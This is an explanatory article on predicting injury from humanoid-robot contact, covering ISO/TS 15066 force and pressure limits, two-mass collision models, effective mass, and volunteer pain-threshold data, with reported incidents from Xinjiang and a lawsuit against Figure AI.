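# Predicting injury from contact with humanoid robots: musculoskeletal body models and force-limit standards

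## Contact between humanoid robots and people, and two ways to judge its danger

A humanoid robot is shaped roughly like a human body, with a trunk, two arms and, in most designs, two legs. This shape lets it work in rooms and with tools made for people. Developers are aiming at factories first, but also at hospitals and homes. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025), a review of the field, lists lifting patients, guiding rehabilitation exercises and supporting elderly and disabled people among the expected jobs.

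Before such a robot starts work near people, someone has to judge whether its touch could injure them. This person, the assessor, is usually a safety engineer at the company that makes or installs the robot. The assessor cannot injure volunteers to find out, and so has to infer the danger from measurements that stop short of injury, tests on dummies or cadavers, or simulation. For decades, factories avoided much of the problem by putting robots behind fences, but a humanoid that helps a patient out of bed cannot work behind one. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, point out that a robot that avoids people too cautiously stops being useful, and that avoidance can still fail, for instance because feedback is slow or the robot wrongly predicts where a person will move.

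In machinery safety, risk combines the severity of a possible harm with its probability. How often a humanoid will hit someone depends on its sensors, its software and where it works. Severity is how much the contact harms the body when it happens.

### The contacts to assess

Six kinds of contact cover most of what can go wrong.

- An arm or leg strikes someone. The blow may last only tens of milliseconds, and the struck body part can move away afterwards, which makes this a transient contact. The force depends on speed, on the hardness and shape of the striking surface, and on the limb's effective mass, meaning the mass with which it acts at the contact point in the direction of the blow. A straight arm that jabs end-on has much of the trunk behind it. The same arm in a sideways swing acts with far less.
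- A hand or joint traps a finger or limb. The trap may be the robot's own elbow as it folds, its closing fingers, or the gap between its forearm and a table. Engineers call this quasi-static contact: the body part cannot escape, so the force lasts as long as the motors keep it up. Pagliarani and colleagues leave clamping out of their formal treatment of impact and sustained contact, because it needs additional criteria.
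- The robot keeps pushing. A hip presses someone against a shelf in a narrow aisle, or a hand leans on a chest. The force may be modest, but the person braces against it, and then their own muscles add to the load on their joints.
- The robot pulls, lifts or supports a person. Contact is the purpose here, as when a humanoid helps someone stand up from a chair. Cardona and colleagues describe the usual control method, impedance control, in which the robot behaves like a spring with a damper and yields when the person pushes back. They also count indirect contact, such as two partners carrying a table, where the force reaches the person through the object and the robot never touches skin.
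- The robot falls on someone. A two-legged machine stays upright only by constant correction, and if it loses power it can collapse. Its weight then does the damage. For a robot of 32 kilograms whose centre of mass drops by half a metre, the energy is about 157 joules.
- The robot's push makes someone fall. A nudge that would not even bruise can put a frail person on the floor, and the floor breaks the hip or the wrist.

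Across all of these, Pagliarani and colleagues trace severity to the size, rate and duration of the load, the geometry of the contact, the body region it reaches, and the person's ability to recoil. A soft, friendly-looking exterior hides some of the causes they list, including stored elastic energy, gravity, and what they call aggressive feedback. In aggressive feedback, a controller trying to bring the robot's hand to a set position increases the motor torque as the gap between the actual and intended positions grows. If a person's forearm is in the way, the gap does not close, and the robot pushes harder.

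### A kick in Xinjiang and a lawsuit in California

Show operators in China hire out the G1, a small humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, to perform martial-arts routines. A video of one such show in the Xinjiang region spread in early June 2026. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, describes a G1 in a clown wig doing a spinning kick and hitting a child in the stomach with its foot. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, adds that the boy was of kindergarten age and had leaned in close. He clutched his stomach and crouched. Both accounts say that he was not seriously injured, but neither cites a medical examination. The Russian state outlet RT reported in RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) that the parents complained that the robot was operated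 by staff, not autonomous, and that the staff gave them no help.

How hard was the kick? Lim gives about 100 newtons and likens this to the impact of a 10-kilogram object, without naming a source. The comparison is muddled, because 98 newtons is what a 10-kilogram object weighs at rest, and its impact could be many times that. Prada repeats two figures from the website Futurism, a weight of roughly 70 pounds (32 kilograms) and joint torques above 100 newton-metres, and admits to not knowing how they translate into a blow to the stomach. They don't, without more information. The average force of an impact is the momentum that the foot loses divided by the time it takes to lose it:

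average force = effective mass × change in speed ÷ duration

If the foot has an effective mass of 2 kilograms, arrives at 4 metres per second and stops in 40 milliseconds, the average force is 200 newtons, with a higher peak. If it stops in 20 milliseconds, the average is 400 newtons. Nobody has published the G1's foot speed, its effective mass or the duration of that contact, so the actual force is unknown. If Lim's figure is right, the kick doubled the child up even though it stayed within the 110 newtons that ISO/TS 15066 permits on the abdomen for lasting contact. That 2016 international specification covers workers who share a workspace with robots, not kindergarten children.

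This was not the first such accident. Lim reports that in March a G1 injured a child at a festival in Shanxi province when it swung its arm during a dance routine, and that a robot at a sports event left its track and ran into a spectator. All three robots hit bystanders in front of cameras. A finger caught in a robot's elbow at a factory would probably never reach the news, so news reports are a poor guide to which contacts are common.

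The other case is a legal complaint against Figure AI, a humanoid maker in Silicon Valley. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Gruendel claims that Figure dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives. He had earlier announced, on the company's behalf, a centre that would help develop safety standards for humanoid robots, according to heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*.

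Gruendel alleges, according to Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs*, that he ran impact tests on the Figure 02, a model that had worked for eleven months on an assembly line at a BMW plant. He says the robot moved at "super-human speed" and the impacts measured "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". He estimated that the force was more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult skull. On another occasion, he says, a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the stainless-steel door. The undated blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* reports further claims from the complaint, that a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head and that employees stood close to the machines without the required barriers or training and without reliable emergency stops.

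A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Press coverage up to December 2026 reports no ruling or settlement.

Even if a court accepted all these claims, the two force figures would be hard to use. Landymore does not say which body region the pain threshold applies to, and pain thresholds differ considerably between regions such as the face and the thigh. Landymore also does not say what the robot hit. A rigid plate on a heavy stand yields a higher reading than a head, which gives way on its neck. An assessor would need both details before concluding anything about skulls.

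### Pain, injury and the Abbreviated Injury Scale

Gruendel's complaint gives one figure as a multiple of a pain threshold and another as a multiple of a fracture force, and the two are easy to confuse. A pain threshold is the force or pressure at which a volunteer first reports pain. Researchers can measure it safely by pressing a device against the skin with slowly increasing force until the volunteer presses a button. They may not load volunteers until a bone breaks, so the permitted forces for robots are based largely on pain.

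Pain usually comes well before damage. If Gruendel's two figures, twenty times the pain threshold and about twice the fracture force, refer to the same blow, then fracture takes roughly ten times the force at which pain begins. That ratio comes from a contested complaint and isn't universal, so it would be a mistake to apply it to a finger or a knee.

Some injuries also give little warning. A padded blow can shake the brain without hurting the scalp much. A blow to the belly can tear the spleen or liver while leaving almost no mark on the skin, and Lim cites unnamed experts who saw this danger in the G1's kick. People with nerve damage, such as from diabetes, may feel nothing while their skin breaks down under hours of pressure, which matters for robots that hold or support patients. A limit set at the onset of pain is therefore cautious for most contacts with healthy adults, but less cautious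 in other cases.

To state how bad an injury is, researchers mostly use the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine maintains it, and its origins lie in the study of car crashes. Trained coders look up each diagnosed injury in a dictionary and read off a grade from 1 to 6. Injuries to the head illustrate the range:

| Grade | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
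| 1 | Minor | Bruised scalp |
| 2 | Moderate | Simple closed crack in the vault of the skull |
| 3 | Serious | Fracture of the base of the skull |
| 4 | Severe | Small bleed between skull and brain |
| 5 | Critical | Large bleed between skull and brain |
| 6 | Maximal, at present untreatable | Crushed skull and brain |

A force large enough to fracture a skull could therefore cause a grade 2 injury, which most people survive without trouble, or something much worse, depending on what happens to the brain. The force on the bone does not determine which, because brain injury depends more on how violently the head accelerates and rotates.

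The grades mainly reflect the threat to life. They are ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5, and averaging them makes little sense. For a person with several injuries, researchers often report only the highest grade. Lasting disability counts for little. A severed finger scores low because it is rarely fatal, though it may end a violinist's career. This makes the scale less suited to judging robots with strong hands. Pain without tissue damage has no grade, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should in principle stay off the scale.

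A grade describes an injury that has already happened. The reports describe the boy in Xinjiang as "not seriously injured", which is not enough to assign a grade. A bruise would be grade 1, while a torn spleen could be anywhere from 2 to 5. To predict a grade beforehand, the assessor needs a function that links load to the probability of injury, and must decide which load to put into it.

### The load at the skin and the load inside the body

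A force sensor between a robot and a person measures the load at the skin. The load on a muscle, tendon, ligament or joint can be much larger or smaller, and a calculation for the elbow shows why.

For example, a person's upper arm hangs down with the forearm horizontal and the palm up, and a robot presses down on the palm with 100 newtons, 35 centimetres from the elbow. The turning effect at the elbow is 100 × 0.35 = 35 newton-metres. To hold the arm still, the muscles that bend the elbow must produce an equal and opposite turning effect. They pull only about 4 centimetres from the joint's axis, so they need a force of 35 ÷ 0.04 = 875 newtons. Ignoring the forearm's weight, the upper-arm bone then presses on the forearm with 875 − 100 = 775 newtons, almost eight times the force of the robot's push.

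If the robot instead presses with the same 100 newtons on the forearm 5 centimetres from the elbow, the muscles must exert 125 newtons and the joint carries 25 newtons. The sensor reading is the same in both cases.

The result also depends on how the person reacts, even if the robot does the same thing. Letting the arm drop hardly loads the muscles, but a startled person who stiffens the arm tenses the muscles on both sides of the elbow. If the triceps, at the back of the arm, pulls with 200 newtons at a distance of 2 centimetres from the axis, the bending muscles have to add 100 newtons to cancel it. Both pulls squeeze the joint, raising the load on it from 775 to 1,075 newtons.

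An assessor who checks only joint loads can also miss injuries. A sharp edge can cut the skin with a force too small to harm a joint, and a fingertip pinched between two metal parts is injured where the force acts. The load at the skin is therefore most of what an assessor needs to judge pinches and cuts. It is much less informative when the robot pulls on an arm, lifts a person under the shoulders, pushes someone who is bracing, or knocks them off balance, because the load then travels through the skeleton and causes injury elsewhere.

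### A table of permitted forces and a simulated body

The established way to judge a contact is to measure its force and pressure and compare them with a table of limits. ISO/TS 15066 listed a maximum force and pressure for each region of the body, and the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2 now includes that table. Pagliarani and colleagues write the comparison for force as a margin, ρ = 1 − F/Fmax, where F is the contact force and Fmax the permitted one. A contact of 50 newtons against a limit of 100 has a margin of 0.5, and a contact exactly at the limit has a margin of 0. If the limit were the pain threshold, Gruendel's figure would put the impact at twenty times the limit, a margin of −19. The method is inexpensive, and two laboratories with the same instrument should get much the same answer. However, a limit holds only for the conditions of the tests behind it.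 Pagliarani and colleagues stress that acceptable limits depend on the user, and say that contact near a premature infant's head or airway, for example, needs its own evidence. The comparison also leaves out posture, bracing and the path of the load through the body.

Standards bodies are still developing both the contact limits and the standards for the robots they apply to. According to *Collaborative Safety*, a project entry from the German standards institute DIN, work began in June 2025 on a successor to ISO/TS 15066 devoted to biomechanical thresholds and data. An overview of robot standards by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA (2025) includes a working draft, ISO/WD 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, as a walking humanoid does. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published since 2021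 and found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies concern physical safety, especially collision avoidance, yielding mechanisms, and handling faults and falls.

The other way is to simulate the person. A musculoskeletal model represents the body as rigid bones linked by joints and moved by muscle-tendon units. Each unit is one muscle with its tendon, modelled as an actuator whose force depends on its activation, its length and how fast it shortens. The assessor places the model in a posture, applies the robot's force at the point of contact and computes the loads on the joints and muscles. This extends the elbow calculation above to the whole body and through time, with dozens or hundreds of muscles instead of two. It lets the assessor distinguish the two pushes that look identical to the sensor. Pagliarani and colleagues note that their margin has a form that also suits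 compression, energy, acceleration or any other measure of injury severity, so here it can be the force in a tendon divided by the force that tears it. Both forces are harder to obtain than a reading at the skin, because the force in the tendon depends on how the person tenses their muscles, which the assessor has to assume, and the force that tears it varies with age and from one person to the next. Because the bones are rigid, the model does not by itself show a fracture or a bruise, which require another kind of model.

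As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a study that uses a musculoskeletal model to predict injury from contact with a humanoid robot. The nearest work has other aims. Cardona and colleagues treat computational models of the human body as one of three foundations for physical contact with humanoids, along with robot control and estimation of the person's intent. Their stated aim is to let a robot respect a partner's comfort, effort and physical limits during a shared task. They also criticize researchers for mostly developing these three areas in isolation. An assessor who wants to predict injury with a musculoskeletal model has to combine methods built for crash research, the study of human movement and industrial robot arms.

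## Checking a contact against the force and pressure limits

ISO/TS 15066 lists its pressure and force limits in separate columns of one table. The two sets of limits come from different sources, and an assessor who knows those sources will trust some entries more than others.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University Medical Center in Mainz, where researchers used a metal block with a 14 by 14 millimetre face and rounded edges to measure the pain thresholds of 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. According to DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers' association that commissioned the study, the limit for each place is the third quartile of the results. Three quarters of the volunteers therefore reported pain at or below the limit, and a robot that stays just inside it may still hurt most people slightly.

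IFA, the association's research institute, evaluated about 180 publications and derived force limits meant to keep any injury below grade 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. IFA's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* traces these limits to a recommendation for German workplaces that preceded ISO/TS 15066. Slides from Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute that runs its own volunteer tests, distinguish values verified on volunteers from unverified values taken from the literature. The force limits are among the unverified values, and they are based on slight injury, not pain.

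For the chest, the force limit is 140 newtons, and the pressure limit is 120 newtons per square centimetre on the breastbone and 170 on the muscle beside it. Force limits range from 65 newtons for the face to 220 for the thigh. These limits apply to quasi-static contact, in which the load is sustained. For transient contact, the assessor doubles them, so the chest's force limit becomes 280 newtons. The doubling does not apply to the skull, forehead or face. DGUV attributes the factor of two to older studies in which people tolerated at least twice as much force, and usually more, when the load was brief.

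The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 kept these numbers unchanged. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard's main text now requires integrators, the companies that build a robot into a workplace, to assess contacts by this method and to measure forces and pressures. The table is in Annex M and the measuring procedure is in Annex N. The contents list of the standard, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), marks both annexes as informative, which in ISO's vocabulary means guidance. An integrator could therefore in principle use other values and defend them, but most will probably treat the table as the rule because the main text refers to it.

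A contact fails if either the force or the pressure is too high. Engineers usually respond by lowering the robot's speed and permitted force. If the pressure is still too high, they have to round the robot's edges, enlarge its contact surfaces or add padding. DGUV counts a limit on force or speed in the test only if it is a certified safety function, so training a controller to touch people gently would not be enough by itself.

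### A collision as two masses and a spring

A lumped-mass model gives a first estimate of the force before anyone builds or measures anything. It treats the robot as a mass mR moving at speed v, the body part as a mass mH at rest, and the tissue between them as a spring of stiffness k. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct the derivation behind the speed limits in ISO/TS 15066.

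When the robot touches the body, the spring starts to compress, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The compression is greatest at the moment when both move at the same speed. Momentum is the same before and after, so this common speed is

v\* = mR·v ÷ (mR + mH)

The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before, and the difference is in the spring:

½·mR·v² − ½·(mR + mH)·v\*² = ½·m·v², where m = mR·mH ÷ (mR + mH)

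The quantity m is the reduced mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses, which is why a heavy robot does not push a light, free hand much harder than a medium-weight robot does. A spring that exerts a force F stores the energy F² ÷ 2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force, and turning the formula round gives the highest speed at which that force stays within a limit Fmax:

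F = v·√(k·m)

vmax = Fmax ÷ √(k·m)

The specification reaches the same result by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption does not affect the peak force, although critics have questioned it because there is a little bounce in real collisions. The force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, before any rebound.

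### A strike to the chest

Suppose a humanoid's arm, with an effective mass of 4 kilograms, hits a standing person's chest at 1 metre per second. ISO/TS 15066 gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre. The reduced mass is 4 × 40 ÷ 44 = 3.64 kilograms, and the peak force is 1 × √(25,000 × 3.64) ≈ 302 newtons. This slightly exceeds the 280 newtons allowed, so the contact fails. The highest speed within this limit is 280 ÷ 302 ≈ 0.93 metres per second, a slow walking pace. At that speed, the chest in the model compresses by about 11 millimetres.

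If the person instead stands with their back against a wall, the chest cannot recoil, so the effective mass of the body becomes infinite and the reduced mass is the robot's 4 kilograms. The peak force rises only slightly, to 316 newtons, because a 40-kilogram chest barely recoils from a 4-kilogram arm even when it is free to move. The difference is large for a hand, which the specification gives a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. The same impact produces about 198 newtons on a free hand and 548 on a hand lying on a table.

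How fast the arm may move towards the person at the wall depends on which limit applies, and the wording of ISO/TS 15066 can leave this unclear. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found that the document defines the two types of contact twice, first by whether the body part can move away and later also by how long the contact lasts. If an arm hits a trapped hand, senses the contact and pulls back at once, the contact is quasi-static by the first definition because the hand had nowhere to go, but too short to be quasi-static by the later one. Kirschner and colleagues list five ways a conscientious assessor could treat this case.

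For the chest against the wall, the permitted speed is 0.89 metres per second under the transient limit of 280 newtons and 0.44 under the quasi-static limit of 140. Zanella and colleagues recommend the lower speed whenever clamping is possible. DGUV's guide applies the transient limit to the initial peak and the quasi-static limit to the force that remains. This seems the most sensible reading, but it requires a measurement, because the spring model covers only the initial peak. The force that remains on a trapped person depends on how hard the robot's joints keep pushing, which the model leaves out. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard has kept the distinction between a constrained body part and one that can recoil, so the dispute over short blows to trapped hands is probably unresolved.

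### The mass behind the blow

The calculation began with an effective mass of 4 kilograms, the hardest number to get right. ISO/TS 15066 gives a simplified estimate, which is half the total mass of the robot's moving parts plus the load it carries. This estimate is the same for every posture and direction.

The shortcut can give too low an effective mass. Consider an arm with a 1-kilogram weight at the elbow, another at the hand, and weightless links of equal length. If the elbow is bent at a right angle and someone pushes the hand sideways, across the forearm, only the weight at the hand has to move, so the effective mass is 1 kilogram. If they push along the forearm, the elbow has to move too, and the effective mass is 2 kilograms. If the arm is straight and they push end-on towards the shoulder, no joint can bend, and the effective mass is that of whatever the shoulder is attached to.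 The shortcut gives 1 kilogram in all three cases.

The better method, which the roboticist Oussama Khatib published in 1995, treats the effective mass as an answer to a question: if a force of one newton acts at the contact point in a given direction, how fast does that point accelerate? In symbols,

1 ÷ mR = uᵀ·J·M⁻¹·Jᵀ·u

Here u is a unit vector in the direction of the blow, M describes how the robot's mass is distributed over its joints, and J describes how joint movements move the contact point. M and J depend on the robot's posture, so they change as it moves. From right to left, Jᵀ turns a push at the contact point into joint torques, M⁻¹ turns the torques into joint accelerations, and J turns these into the acceleration of the contact point.

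For one posture of a Franka Emika arm, Kirschner and colleagues calculated 2.9 kilograms by Khatib's method and 5.5 by the shortcut. Zanella and colleagues sampled postures and directions of the same arm and found that the shortcut lowers its average permitted speed towards a chest by more than 40 per cent. The shortcut is overcautious in those postures, but it can also be too lenient. In *Humanoid robots*, a lecture course in Prague, Hoffmann (2024) reports collision tests in which the force varied by 100 per cent across a robot's workspace. The speed, masses and stiffness were the same throughout, so the specification predicted a single value.

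The shortcut of counting half the moving mass is almost meaningless for a walking robot. Engineers devised it for arms bolted to a table, whose heavy links near the base hardly move, but a humanoid's trunk and legs move too. For a 35-kilogram humanoid, the shortcut gives a mass of 17.5 kilograms and a permitted speed towards a chest of 0.51 metres per second. That limit is far too strict if the robot brushes someone with a loosely swinging forearm of perhaps 2 kilograms, for which 1.28 metres per second would be acceptable. It is too lenient if the robot walks into someone with a locked, outstretched arm, because nearly all of its 35 kilograms may then be behind the hand, which lowers the permitted speed to 0.41 metres per second.

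Khatib's method also works for a humanoid, but M and J then have to include the free movement of the trunk and the grip of the feet on the floor. The effective mass changes with every step, as a foot leaves the ground. It does not include the effect of the controller, so a robot that stiffens its joints to keep its balance when it bumps into something will push harder than expected from its inertia alone.

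### When the robot falls on someone

A fall is far outside the range of this calculation. If the 35-kilogram humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by half a metre, it gains 35 × 9.81 × 0.5 ≈ 172 joules. The spring that represents the chest can store 280² ÷ (2 × 25,000) ≈ 1.6 joules before the force exceeds the transient limit. The falling robot therefore carries about 110 times the permitted energy.

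Some of this energy will not reach the person. In the two-mass model, the share that compresses the body is mH ÷ (mR + mH). If the robot hit a free 40-kilogram chest as a rigid block, the share would be 53 per cent, or 92 joules. But a robot that has dropped half a metre is more likely to land on someone who is sitting, lying down or small. With a floor or the back of a chair behind the person, the share approaches 100 per cent. However, the robot's knees or hands may hit the ground first, its joints may fold, and its shell may crumple, all of which reduce the energy that reaches the person. There seem to be no published measurements of how the energy of a falling humanoid divides between the floor, the robot and a person.

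The result does not depend on them, because the contact passes only if less than 1 per cent of the energy goes into the chest. If 10 per cent does, the spring formula gives a force of about 930 newtons, more than three times the limit. If all of it does, the formula gives 2,900 newtons and a chest compressed by almost 12 centimetres, roughly half its depth. Ribs would break well before that, and a linear spring does not describe a chest with broken ribs. These figures are enough to show that the fall far exceeds the limits, but they cannot be used to estimate the injury.

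Even a slow fall can exceed the force limit. A 35-kilogram robot weighs 343 newtons, and the limit for lasting contact with the chest is 140 newtons. If the robot comes to rest on someone's chest, the force exceeds that limit once the chest carries more than about two fifths of the robot's weight.

### Measuring the force

Because the formula depends so much on its inputs, the standard requires integrators to measure the force and pressure of the contact. Hartmann and colleagues mention a separate ISO document on test methods, ISO/PAS 5672:2023, and Annex N of the standard contains a similar procedure. DGUV's guide describes the basic technique.

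The measuring device imitates a body part. It has a force sensor behind a spring, a pressure-sensitive film on the surface and, for some body regions, a rubber-like pad in front of the spring. The spring's stiffness matches the region, from 10 newtons per millimetre for the abdomen to 150 for the skull. The tester fixes the device where a contact could happen and lets the robot run into it at full working speed. The electronics record the force at least 1,000 times a second and filter out vibrations above 100 hertz. The tester reads off the lasting force and any initial peak in a clamping test, but only the peak in a free-impact test.

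The device is fixed even in tests that represent a free impact, because a moving device would give different readings each time. The reading is therefore too high for light body parts. By the spring formula, a 4-kilogram arm exerts about 2.8 times as much force on a fixed device as on a free hand, but only 5 per cent more than on a free chest. The device's spring also affects the reading. DGUV lets testers use a single hard spring of 75 newtons per millimetre for everything below the neck, reasoning that changing springs altered the results only slightly. That is plausible for slow clamping, in which the motors set the force. In a fast impact, the formula predicts that this spring gives 1.7 times the force of a chest spring. To correct for this, a practical guideline from IFA supplies a table for converting the readings to the stiffness of the actual body region.

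Kirschner and colleagues tested how well the formula predicts such measurements. They calculated the speed at which each of four commercial robot arms should produce 280 newtons, the transient limit, on a trapped hand, and then ran the arms into a measuring device at that speed. The readings ranged from 228 to 427 newtons. For the one arm with a full dynamic model, they replaced the shortcut for the effective mass with Khatib's method and still measured 347 and 413 newtons. They suggest that the causes include how sensitively the robot detects a contact and how quickly it brakes, which the formula leaves out. For the back they report the opposite error, with forces often more than 100 newtons below the prediction, but this result is doubtful because the speeds listed for the back are mostly the same as for the hand. At 0.40 metres per second, the formula with the specification's values for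 the back gives about 176 newtons for the Franka arm, not 420, and they measured 147 and 191.

They therefore advise against using the formula for short blows to a trapped body part, and propose maps of measured forces for each robot and speed instead. Measuring one contact point against one body part took them about 50 minutes. They estimate that checking three points against two body parts would take more than five hours, and the check would have to be repeated whenever the workplace changes. A fixed arm repeats a few movements, but a humanoid that walks about and handles whatever it finds has too many possible contact points to measure them all.

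If a robot cannot identify which part of the body it is about to hit, its speed limit has to be low enough for contact with the face. For the Franka arm, Zanella and colleagues calculate a limit of about 0.15 metres per second for a free impact, and 0.10 if the person might be trapped. A robot that could reliably recognise a free arm or trunk in front of it could move more than ten times as fast.

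### What newer volunteers felt

The most thorough test of the force limits so far is *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (2022), by Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, a group that included trauma surgeons. They tested 112 people at 28 of 29 places on the body, leaving out a muscle at the side of the neck because physicians feared damaging the nerves beneath it.

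For lasting contact, an operator turned a crank that pushed a probe into the skin at one millimetre per second until the volunteer pressed a switch. For impacts, a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms swung against the body, a little faster each time, until the volunteer reported pain. The pain threshold lies between the last painless swing and the first painful one, so the researchers used the midpoint. They used two probes, a foam disc 3 centimetres across for blunt contact and the metal block from the Mainz study for semi-sharp contact. From about 29,000 readings, they calculated the third quartile for a workforce that is 70 per cent male. The table compares their results for the foam disc with the specification, in newtons.

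| Place on the body | Lasting, ISO/TS 15066 | Lasting, volunteers | Impact, ISO/TS 15066 | Impact, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 | 107 | 130 | 142 |
| Jaw muscle | 65 | 40 | 65 | 68 |
| Breastbone | 140 | 79 | 280 | 106 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 61 | 220 | 94 |
| Lower back | 210 | 109 | 420 | 184 |
| Thigh muscle | 220 | 142 | 440 | 204 |
| Back of the hand | 140 | 145 | 280 | 252 |
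| Pad of the forefinger | 140 | 151 | 280 | 391 |
| Shin | 130 | 149 | 260 | 265 |

The old limits are still sound for the hand and shin, but those for the trunk and thigh are roughly two to three times the force at which most volunteers reported pain. Replacing the chest limit of 280 newtons with 106 would lower the permitted speed in the strike calculated above from 0.93 to 0.35 metres per second.

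A blow of 280 newtons to the chest does not necessarily injure people. The volunteers stopped at slight pain, and IFA chose its force values to prevent injury. But as Behrens and colleagues describe it, ISO/TS 15066 rules out any contact beyond the onset of pain, and the force limits for the trunk do not prevent such contact. An assessor who passes a chest contact at 270 newtons can reasonably claim that it will probably not injure a healthy adult, but not that it will be painless.

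The doubling for short contacts is better supported, at least on average. Across the body, the volunteers tolerated 1.8 times as much force and 2.8 times as much pressure in an impact as in lasting contact. But the force ratio varied from 1.1 to 2.7, and it was only about 1.3 on the breastbone.

The pressure limits are also open to question. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz procedure with 11 volunteers and the same block. The third quartile of their pain thresholds at the breastbone was 49 newtons per square centimetre, against 120 in the specification. With so few people the figure is uncertain, but the upper end of its confidence interval is still only 73. Volunteers have to judge when discomfort becomes pain, and two laboratories can easily train them to judge it differently.

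The thresholds also depend on who took part. The volunteers were all between 16 and 67, and the researchers excluded anyone with a relevant medical condition. Even within this group, men's thresholds were higher than women's at many places on the body. The fitted model puts the male threshold for a blunt blow to the breastbone at about 1.7 times the female one, so a limit set for a mostly male factory is too high for a mostly female hospital ward. The volunteers also wore sleep masks and headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before the load arrived. The thresholds therefore apply to a relaxed body, although someone who sees a robot's arm coming will usually brace.

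More limits are being developed. Fraunhofer IFF (2021) used its volunteer data to calculate pressure and force limits for all 29 places on the body. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft report on contact with moving machine parts in general, adds energy limits and a category for sliding contact, but ISO has sent it back to the committee.

### Does a larger contact area allow more force?

Humanoid makers often cover their robots in soft padding, which spreads the force of a contact over a larger area. Zanella and colleagues argue that the permitted force should increase in proportion to the contact area. They interpret the specification's force limits as pressure limits multiplied by a nominal area of at most 1 square centimetre. Under this interpretation, a robot with twice the contact area would be allowed to move twice as fast.

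The force limits cannot be derived by multiplying the pressure limits by a single contact area. With an area of 1 square centimetre, the face would have a limit of 110 newtons instead of 65, and the hand at least 190 instead of 140. No other single area reproduces all the force limits either. According to DGUV, the force limits come from the literature review, and they exist for large and padded contacts, where the pressure is low but the force can still overload deeper tissue or knock the person over.

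Contact area affects the permissible force only when the contact is small. DGUV (2019) plots permissible force against contact area as a line that starts out straight, with a slope equal to the pressure limit. The separate force limit caps this line. For lasting contact on the breastbone, where the pressure limit is 120 newtons per square centimetre, the line reaches the 140-newton force limit at 140 ÷ 120 ≈ 1.2 square centimetres, assuming even pressure. Doubling the area from 1 to 2 square centimetres therefore raises the permitted force by only a sixth, from 120 to 140 newtons. An assessor who scaled the force in proportion to area would let a padded forearm with 20 square centimetres of contact press on someone's chest with 2,400 newtons instead of 140. Padding that spreads the contact further makes it more comfortable and, if soft enough, lowers the peak force of a blow, but it does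 not raise the limit.

### A push that passes the check

Tissue also differs from a linear spring because it stiffens as it compresses and resists fast loads more than slow ones. Behrens and colleagues call the linear spring model a considerable simplification, though they also cite earlier impact studies in which it estimated peak force well. For the low-force impacts that the limits allow, an error in the effective mass probably matters more than an error in the spring model.

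Improving the spring in the model would not help with contacts that load the body away from the point of contact. In the elbow example, the robot pressed on a person's palm with 100 newtons. That is below the 140-newton limit for lasting contact on the hand, and the same push on the forearm near the elbow is below the limit of 160 there. Both pass if the pressure is also low enough, but the push on the palm loads the elbow joint with 775 newtons and the push on the forearm with 25. Zanella and colleagues describe the same problem in cooperative work such as carrying a load together, where prolonged or repeated loading can strain muscles and joints without any collision. They call for models that include the human musculoskeletal chain, which a single mass and spring cannot represent.

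## Choosing a model of the body

An assessor who wants to know what happens to the joint behind the point of contact, or whether the person falls over, needs a model that represents more of the body than a lumped-mass model does. The assessor then has to find more measurements, justify more assumptions and wait longer for a result.

| Model | What goes in | What comes out | Cost of one contact |
|---|---|---|---|
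| Lumped-mass | Two masses, a stiffness, a speed | Peak force and compression at the point of contact | A pocket calculator |
| Passive multibody | Size and mass of each body segment, stiffness of the joints, posture, the push | Movement of the whole body, speed at which the head or hip hits the floor | Seconds on a laptop |
| Musculoskeletal | The same, plus the path and strength of each muscle and how the person tenses it | Muscle and tendon forces, loads on the joints, movement of a body that resists | Seconds, plus minutes to hours if a controller has to learn to drive the muscles |
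| Finite-element | Shape and material of each tissue | Stress and strain in bone, ligament, fat and skin | Hours on many processors |

A passive multibody model consists of rigid segments connected by joints that resist movement. It has no muscles, so it moves much as a crash-test dummy would. Crash researchers have long used these models to calculate how a car throws a pedestrian. A musculoskeletal model adds muscles, and a finite-element model replaces the rigid segments with deformable tissue.

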